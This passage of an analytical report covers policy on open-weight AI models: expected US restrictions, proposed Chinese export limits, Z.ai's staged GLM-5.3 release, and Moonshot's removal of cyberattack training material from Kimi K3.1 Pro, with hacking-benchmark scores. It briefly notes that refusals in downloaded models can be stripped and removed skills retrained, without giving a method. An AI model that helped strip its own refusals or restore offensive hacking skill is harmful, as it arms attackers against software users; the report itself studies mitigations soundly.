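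In July, Lambert feared a ban or indefinite delay for open models well above the level of GLM-5.2, and expected it within six months. About five weeks are left, and it has not come. Moonshot has since published two stronger models. The government has taken a narrower step, an order made public in October that bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Mint. Lambert had expected the first measures to cover Chinese models and government use, and feared that broader ones would follow.

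China may also restrict releases. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and limiting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the final rules covered general-purpose models that can do either, they could affect open development more than an American ban would, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.

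### Releasing weights with less hacking ability

Some Chinese developers are looking for a middle course. In August Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing the weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told the journalists Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds. The delay lasted at most six or seven weeks. At the repair rate in the earlier example, defenders could fix about a fifth of the remaining flaws in six weeks.

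Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. It then compared the model with a version trained with that material, using Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
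| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they removed less than 10 of the 57 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The most likely reason is that much of hacking ability follows from skill at programming. Lambert had guessed in April that most of Mythos's hacking ability could come from training a model to be extremely good at writing code. If so, a developer can't remove much more of the ability without making the model worse at the work customers want it for. Other people can also train the missing material back into a downloaded copy, though that probably takes more effort than removing a model's refusals.

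Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It met this aim on its own test, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher. But this standard is relative, so each time another developer releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot can publish a more dangerous one and still meet the standard.
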